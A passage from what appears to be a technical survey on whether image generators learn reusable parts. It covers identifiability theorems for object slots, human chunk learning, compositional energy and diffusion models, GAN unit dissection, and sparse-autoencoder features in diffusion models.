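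*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for questions about rendered scenes. Codes divided into objects did better on the harder new combinations, and codes without that division matched or surpassed them only with enough varied data.

### Occlusion, shadows and joined letters

Objects in real images affect one another's pixels. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) allows this as long as "parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of different concepts". For example, moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, but a cylinder's reflection on a cube leaves the cube intact.

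The paper defines the complexity of interactions using derivatives. At order 0, two slots never affect the same pixel, as in the 2023 theorem. At order 1, they can affect the same pixel but their mixed second derivatives are zero, which gives Lachapelle and colleagues' additive decoder. At order 2, the mixed second derivatives can be nonzero but the mixed third derivatives must be zero, so the decoder may contain terms such as z₁z₂. The paper proves that, at each of these orders, the slots are identifiable if interactions within a slot are more complex than those between slots and some further technical conditions hold.

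Calculating these derivatives for large images is impractical, so Brady and colleagues used a decoder that shows how much each pixel draws on each slot, and added an interaction penalty for pixels that drew on several. They also kept the usual variational autoencoder penalty on information. On CLEVR6, the score for separating objects rose from 92.7 without penalties to 96.5 with both, close to Slot Attention's 97.0. With the interaction penalty alone, it was 79.2. The model also reproduced reflections that a more restricted decoder missed.

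Occlusion does not fit neatly into this scheme. Suppose that an object of constant brightness B moves in front of another with brightness A(z₂), and that the front object's mask is m(z₁). The pixel has brightness

m(z₁) · B + (1 − m(z₁)) · A(z₂)

and its mixed derivative is −m′(z₁) · A′(z₂). This is zero except where the front object's edge crosses a pixel that the object behind is also changing. Only a few pixels in any one image break the additive rule, but they do break it. The order-2 theory allows low-degree polynomial terms, which can only approximate the abrupt change at an edge.

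Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, bring these theorems into one framework and add a condition that permits more overlap. Under this condition, the pixels that a number in one slot affects can overlap with those that a number in another slot affects, but neither set may contain the other.

| Situation | One slot per pixel | Additive image | Overlap without containment |
|---|---|---|---|
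| Partial occlusion | Fails | Generally fails | Can hold |
| Shadow or reflection of a visible object | Fails | Generally fails | Can hold |
| Object visible only in a reflection | Fails | Generally fails | Fails |

Under the more permissive condition, the theorem also requires that the learned decoder have no more links between latent numbers and pixels than the true one, and it excludes some special cases in which effects cancel.

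Handwriting breaks the stricter rules in a similar way. Where two black strokes cross, a pixel in the middle stays black if either stroke moves slightly, so it depends on neither. Pixels at the corners of the crossing can depend on both. The strokes also don't add, since a sum would make the crossing twice as dark. In joined handwriting, the line between two letters stretches when either letter moves, so its pixels depend on both letters. Each letter usually also has ink of its own, so the containment condition might still hold.

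Printers often cast "fi" as a ligature, a single piece of metal in which the top of the "f" replaces the dot of the "i". The two halves of the ligature never move separately, so a method that identifies parts by how they move should treat it as one part. This matches the printer's type, although a reader sees two letters.

Repeated letters raise a more basic problem. If two copies of "e" each have their own slot, swapping the slots leaves the page unchanged, so the generator is not invertible. Lachapelle and colleagues state that their theory does not cover indistinguishable objects. Matthes and colleagues relax the invertibility assumption, requiring only that nearby latent values give different images. None of these theorems covers letters that are either on or off at fixed positions, because they all use derivatives and so require latent variables that change smoothly. The uniqueness conditions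 for non-negative factorization suit fixed positions better, but they require the images to include every combination of parts.

Even where the slot theorems apply, they do not guarantee that two copies of a letter share one stored shape.

### What training finds and what people see

Parts can be unique in theory even if no practical program finds them. The theorems describe a model that reconstructs images perfectly and meets every other condition, but training may not produce such a model. Matthes and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on artificial data with increasing overlap between slots. Minimising compositional contrast worked well when the overlap was small, but with more overlap, training was more likely to end in a poor solution. The sprite model that built a heart from two ellipses had a similar problem, since its small remaining error put it outside any guarantee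 of this kind.

According to two principles from the psychology of perception, people group things that move together and things that look alike. Brady and colleagues' 2023 definition of an object agrees with both principles, which makes it plausible, but they did not test whether people would choose the same parts.

People also use a shape's outline to find its parts. Hoffman and Richards (1984) proposed in *Parts of Recognition* that people divide objects where the surface bends inward most sharply, such as where a finger meets the palm. This rule can divide a single unfamiliar shape, without the repetition that description length requires or the variation required by the slot theorems.

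Other experiments show that people also learn parts from repetition. In *Unsupervised Statistical Learning of Higher-Order Spatial Structures from Visual Scenes*, Fiser and Aslin (2001) arranged 12 unfamiliar shapes into six fixed pairs and showed adults scenes that each contained three of the pairs. Nobody told the adults about the pairs or asked them to look for anything. Afterwards, the participants could tell the true pairs from other combinations of the same shapes.

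In *Encoding Multielement Scenes*, Fiser and Aslin (2005) found that people remembered a combination less well when it was part of a larger group than when it stood alone. This resembles the first row of the "qu" table, where storing the whole makes it unnecessary to store its pieces.

*Bayesian Learning of Visual Chunks by Human Observers* (Orbán, Fiser and colleagues, 2008) gives evidence that people learn more than which shapes often appear together. People recognised the true groups of shapes well above chance even in scenes designed so that the statistics of pairs gave no useful information about those groups. A model that described the scenes with the smallest sufficient set of chunks had predicted this.

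These results support description length as an explanation of how people learn unfamiliar groups of shapes. They do not show which code people use, and whether "qu" is one part or two can depend on the code. English readers call "q" and "u" two letters partly because someone taught them the alphabet, a form of supervision that an unsupervised model lacks.

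## Features inside GANs and diffusion models

Large image generators have no alphabet of parts either, and nothing in their design makes them learn one. They might learn parts anyway, since a network that draws thousands of churches would use its weights more efficiently if it learned to draw doors only once. The regenerated photographs in which a leopard became a butterfly with the same spots were weak evidence of shared features, but did not identify any. Researchers have looked for such features by building generators that must divide each image into components, and by searching ordinary generators after training.

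A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image through a series of layers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a generator of kitchen images that uses 15 layers to turn 512 random numbers into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

A diffusion model turns pure noise into an image step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the noise added to real images during training. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion as having three components: a network that encodes the prompt, a network that uses that encoding to remove noise from a compressed version of the image, and a decoder that turns the result into pixels.

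### Adding energies instead of pictures

Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts*, presented COMET, which describes each component of an image by an energy function. This function takes a whole image and returns a number that is low if the image contains the component and high if it does not. An encoder infers K latent vectors z₁ to z_K from an image, and the model redraws the image by finding the picture x with the lowest total energy:

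x = argmin Σ_k E(x, z_k)

One network computes all the energies, and only the latent vector differs between components. To find the image x, the program starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the sum of the energies. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the original image.

Composing components by minimizing their total energy differs from addition, OR and layering. Suppose that one component's energy at a pixel of brightness x is (x − 0.2)² and another's is 3(x − 0.6)². Adding the two brightnesses that minimize the separate energies would give 0.8, but the total energy is lowest at 0.5, which is closer to the minimum of the steeper energy. If the second energy does not depend on this pixel, the brightness is 0.2. Energies can therefore act like masks, and they can also represent lighting, which affects every pixel that the objects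 occupy.

To recombine two images, the program encodes both, picks some or all of the latent vectors from each, and minimises the sum of their energies. Du and colleagues kept all the vectors to combine two CLEVR scenes of four objects each into one scene with all eight, and the objects occluded one another fairly consistently. A fixed-length latent code like β-VAE's has no extra dimensions for four more objects.

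Du and colleagues also argued that energy functions are easier to learn than a decoder, because checking whether an image satisfies a set of constraints can be much easier than producing one that does.

### Objects or lighting from the same method

The parts COMET finds depend on its settings. With latent vectors of 64 numbers, it divided CLEVR scenes into the lighting, the floor and all the objects together. With vectors of 16 numbers, a different encoder and extra inputs that gave each pixel's position, it found the individual objects. The score for separating objects was about 0.41 with neither short vectors nor position inputs, 0.64 with short vectors alone, and 0.89 with both.

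Short vectors can't describe much of the scene, and position inputs make it easier to describe one small region. Du and colleagues used this to get both kinds of component from one model. They made CLEVR scenes with more varied lighting and gave the model five energy functions, the first without position inputs. The first captured the lighting and the others captured objects, but some recombined scenes had the wrong lighting in places.

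On faces, COMET's components appeared to control hair colour, skin colour, facial expression and background lighting. These are factors of variation, whereas a single CLEVR object is closer to a part. The same training objective can therefore produce either, depending largely on the settings the researchers choose. For Jung and colleagues, the mixing rule played that role.

### Adding denoising functions

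Training COMET is slow and unstable because the program has to work out how each weight affects a long series of changes to the pixels. Su, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Image Decomposition with Diffusion Models*, avoided this with Decomp Diffusion. A diffusion model's noise prediction shows which way to change the pixels to make an image more probable, much as the slope of an energy function does. Adding predictions therefore has a similar effect to adding energies. If x_t is the image after t steps of added noise ε, training minimises

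‖ε − Σ_k ε_θ(x_t, t, z_k)‖²

where ε_θ is the denoising network. Each training example requires only one denoising step. To recombine images A and B, one might take z₁ and z₂ from A and z₃ and z₄ from B, start from fresh noise, and add the four predictions at every step. Later work writes the sum as an average, which makes no real difference while the number of components stays the same.

The images were much sharper than COMET's. Su and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images and is lower when they are more alike. FID fell from 62.6 to 16.5 for reconstructed faces and from 103.8 to 11.5 for CLEVR. The method could also combine objects from two models trained on different sets of toy scenes by adding their predictions.

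The evidence about the components is weaker. Su and colleagues chose the names of the face components (facial features, hair colour, skin tone and hair shape) by looking at them. They report that the model almost always separated the objects in CLEVR correctly, but they did not score this because the model produces no masks. On Falcor3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with known lighting and camera positions, the mutual information gap was 26.5 out of 100 with latent vectors of 64 numbers, but only 11.7 with 32 numbers and 13.0 with 128.

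The user also has to choose the number of components. The model returned duplicates when this number was too high and missed some components when it was too low. If the latent vectors are too large, each one can encode the whole image instead of a single component.

### A discriminator for recombined images

Neither method trains on recombined images, so both can reconstruct images well even if their components don't fit together when recombined. In Falcor3D scenes, for example, Decomp Diffusion spread information about the camera over several components, so swapping one of them between images could overlay the walls of one view on those of another.

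Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*, added a penalty for this. During training, they mix the components of two images:

z̃_k = S_k z_k(A) + (1 − S_k) z_k(B)

Each switch S_k is 0 or 1 and determines which image supplies component k. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify whether a picture was made from mixed components or from the components of one image. The generator and encoder are trained to minimise the usual reconstruction error plus −λ log D(x̃), where D(x̃) is the discriminator's estimated probability that the mixed picture x̃ came from a single image. The discriminator receives the result of one denoising step, because running the full process during training would take too long.

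Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 recombined images for each data set and compared them with the originals. Their baseline was their own version of Decomp Diffusion. The table gives FID with the reported spread.

| Images | Decomp Diffusion | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces | 82.7 ± 19.4 | 44.0 ± 0.8 |
| Falcor3D | 157.1 ± 9.5 | 130.2 ± 3.6 |
| Virtual KITTI driving scenes | 88.5 ± 3.8 | 84.2 ± 0.2 |
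| CLEVR | 25.7 ± 3.8 | 24.2 ± 0.2 |

The improvement is large for faces and clear for Falcor3D, but for the driving scenes and CLEVR it is about as small as the variation in the older method's scores. The method may suit faces better than sets of objects because its formula always replaces component k with component k, which is Jung and colleagues' rule for attributes.

Wang and colleagues generated images from one component at a time and swapped single components between images to show what each component contained. In Falcor3D, the lighting and camera components could change separately without damaging the scene. When the penalty weight λ was 0.02, twice the value that worked well, two components in one example produced nearly the same picture whatever the input. A strong penalty can lead the model to learn such useless components because swapping a component that never changes doesn't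 damage the image.

A small artificial test shows the limits of this training signal. Wang and colleagues mixed three known factors together and trained only a change of coordinates against the discriminator. The average squared distance of recombined samples from the centre of the data fell from 7.64 to 4.10, close to the 3.99 for real samples, but the learned coordinates' correlation with the true factors rose only from 0.60 to 0.76. So realistic recombinations are evidence that components work together, but not that they match the process behind the images.

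The components of all three models meet some of the criteria for a part. They combine well, and swapping one usually has a visible and specific effect. But like slots, they hold the content of one image and are not stored parts. It is unclear whether people would recognise the components, because the researchers named them.

### Switching off trees and adding doors

An ordinary GAN has no components to swap, so in 2018 Bau and colleagues looked for parts among the units in its layers. A unit in the generator produces a map of its activity at each position. The researchers compared each map with the regions a segmentation program labelled as, say, "tree". They then searched for a small set of units with a large average causal effect on the area covered by trees.

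Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that turning off 20 tree units in a generator of church scenes removed more than half of the tree pixels. The generator left other objects intact and drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. In conference rooms, turning off sets of 20 units out of 512 removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. The researchers suggest that the generator had not learned to produce conference rooms without chairs.

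Adding objects depended even more on the surroundings. Setting 20 door units to a fixed high value at one position could produce a door where the building had a window or bricks. The new door matched the building in size, angle and style. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppressed its effect.

These units resemble the placement maps of the letter network, since the same door units work at many positions and in many images. But the generator doesn't store a particular door. Later layers determine the door's appearance from its surroundings, so nobody can inspect the door before the generator draws it. The rule for combining parts also isn't fixed, and activating door units in the sky doesn't produce a door there.

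A single unit rarely represents a complete part. In one living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in a layer matched sofas. In the 2020 study, one unit in a kitchen generator predicted whether the picture contained a large window with 78.2% accuracy, but the generator also produced windows when that unit was inactive. In one layer of the kitchen generator, more units matched parts of objects (41) than whole objects (19).

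### Latent directions

A GAN's input also has structure. The 2020 study cites earlier work in which moving gradually from one input vector to another smoothly changed the layout of a room or the texture of an object. Moving the input vector in a particular direction can therefore cause a recognisable property of the generated image to change.

The input vector has no map of positions, so a step along a latent direction changes the starting point for the whole image, whereas the door units can act at a chosen place on the left wall. Adding two different steps combines two changes, but adding the same step twice moves further in the same direction and does not place a second copy. A latent direction is usually a factor of variation rather than a reusable part, even when its effect is easy to name.

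### Rewriting a layer's activity

Individual units are awkward candidates for parts because one unit can respond to several unrelated things, and one object can need many units. A sparse autoencoder looks for better features by rewriting a layer's activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If h is the activity at one position in the image, the approximation is

h′ = Σ_i s_i f_i + b

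Here f_i is a dictionary vector, s_i is its strength, nearly all the strengths are zero, and b is a constant vector. A simple encoder computes the strengths. Training minimises

‖h − h′‖² + λ R(s)

where R(s) is larger when more features are active, often with a further penalty for features that are never used. Another option is to keep only the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. The version in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, so some positions can use more features than others.

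Suppose a layer has two units with activity (3, 4). With the dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs two features, with strengths 3 and 4. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone gives the same activity at strength 5. The larger dictionary allows a lower R, whether R counts the active features or adds up their strengths.

The sum of dictionary vectors resembles non-negative matrix factorization, but it reconstructs the network's activations instead of the image. Dictionary vectors can also contain negative numbers, so one feature can cancel part of another. Because later layers turn the activations into pixels, finding out what a feature does to the image requires an experiment.

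In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. They collected activity at 16 by 16 positions for 1.5 million prompts and trained dictionaries, some with 5,120 features or more, on each of four blocks of the network. They edited images by adding a feature's vector to the activity in a chosen region, or subtracting it. The features also worked, without further training, in versions of the model that remove noise over more steps.

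They tested the features by transferring them between images. For example, given one prompt for a pig and another for a bunny, they replaced some features in the bunny's region with features from the pig's. Over 296 pairs of prompts, they measured how well the edited image matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original. They report that dictionary features allowed finer transfers than individual units or the full activity. Features from one block were most effective for adding, removing or changing objects, while features from another were most effective for changing colour, background and style. The same dictionary method can therefore find features that act like parts in one block and like properties in another.

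### Larger diffusion models

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) extended this to FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. They found that in a standard sparse autoencoder, more than 99% of the features were almost never active. Rescaling the model's activity first reduced this to under 30%. A language model then described each feature from the images that activated it most, and judged whether other images fitted the description. On this test, the features scored better than FLUX.1's own units.

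Adding a feature often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt already suited it. An anime feature changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details. Like a door unit that needs a wall, a feature that works only in certain pictures is less reusable than its highest-scoring examples suggest.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, tested single features more systematically, using 150 dictionaries from two diffusion models. To find a feature for "red dress", for example, they proceed as follows:

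1. For each feature, they collect the 64 image patches from different pictures that activate it most.
2. An image-and-text network, SigLIP 2, encodes the patches, and they average the codes.
3. They encode the text "red dress", subtract the code for "dress", and choose the feature whose average is closest to the difference.
4. They add that feature's vector to the activity inside the dress at every denoising step, while keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same.

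Without the subtraction, a search for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses in general. The subtraction gave larger average gains in every setting tested, but did not consistently preserve the rest of the picture.

Across 1,000 cases, the average gain from a single feature was up to 86% of the gain from a reference method that could use the network's activity for a picture with the desired change. This is good evidence that some single features can control a colour, material or texture. But the measure is favourable, because Xu and colleagues used the best strength for each case and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results.

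Unlike the GAN test for trees, this benchmark also measured changes outside the target region. In one example with a dress, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change elsewhere without improving the match. The feature was causal, but it did not meet the requirement that nothing else change. Some dictionaries also reconstructed the activity accurately while using few of their features, so low reconstruction error again did not reliably indicate useful features.

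### General and specific features

An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes all its strengths in one pass, which makes it a recognition network for features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces that pass with matching pursuit, an older method that chooses features one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activity vector as the remainder.
2. Choose the dictionary vector that best matches the remainder.
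3. Subtract that vector, at the strength that fits best.
4. Repeat with what is left.

Suppose the activity is (2, 0) and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their dot products with the activity are 2 and 1.6, so both features seem to be present. Matching pursuit selects the first feature and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a residual of zero, so the second feature is not used, a form of explaining away.

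The aim is to find features that form a tree, with general features above more specific ones. The paper's test used 20 planted features. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those each had three more specific features below them. Two standard autoencoders tended to merge the specific features with the general one above them. A third autoencoder, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between features on the same level. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and these relations unless features on the same level were very similar.

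Merging could spoil a switching test, because if a feature for dogs also contained the general feature for animals, turning off the animal feature might leave dogs unchanged. But the researchers tested matching pursuit on networks that encode images, such as CLIP and DINOv2, where it rebuilt the activity better with the same number of features. They did not test whether the features could change a generated picture. The tree also differs from the hierarchies of strokes and digits because a specific feature is a kind of the general one, not necessarily a piece of it.

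### Labels that people supply

A common objection to all this work is that people label a feature after looking at a few striking pictures and overlook everything that does not fit. For example, in the 2018 GAN study, people who saw the 20 pictures in which one unit was most active called it "sofa", while the segmentation program, using 1,000 pictures, matched it with ceilings.

One way to test whether people are imagining a unit's meaning is to ask several of them to describe it separately. Bau and colleagues collected between five and nine descriptions for each of the 512 units in a layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, or about 39%, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. That is too many to dismiss as imagination, but most of the units still had no meaning that people agreed on.

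Switching tests provide stronger evidence about a label, because a wrong label should lead to a failed prediction. If switching off the units labelled "tree" removes trees from new pictures, the label is at least useful. But the segmentation program can recognize only the categories that people gave it. One unit consistently marked the white bars above and below some images, and the program had no category for them. A search based on human labels could therefore miss parts that a generator uses but people don't name.

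Automatic labels do not remove the problem, because a label can score well whether its feature represents a part or a property. Shabalin and colleagues also tried a method that builds its dictionary directly from examples of the network's activity. Its labels scored about as well as the sparse autoencoder's, but its features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's represented more concrete things such as hats and faces.

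### Dictionaries that change

The difference between those two dictionaries supports another objection, that the features depend on the method as much as on the generator. Changing a dictionary's size can also change its features, as in the example where adding one vector replaced two features with one. A larger dictionary might split a feature for dogs into features for several breeds. Changing the random seed can also produce different features, because training may reach different dictionaries that rebuild the activity almost equally well.

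Defenders can reply that a change of scale is not necessarily an error. A page consists of both letters and strokes, so a small dictionary and a large one could both describe it correctly. This reply works when the features of one dictionary are pieces or special cases of those in the other, but not when two dictionaries of the same size divide the activity in unrelated ways.

A switching test also remains valid whatever other dictionaries contain. If adding a vector reliably puts a hat on a person, that result holds even if a second training run never finds the vector, which may be enough for editing pictures. Claiming that the generator itself is built from a particular set of parts requires more evidence, such as training several dictionaries with different seeds and sizes and checking which features recur and have the same effect.
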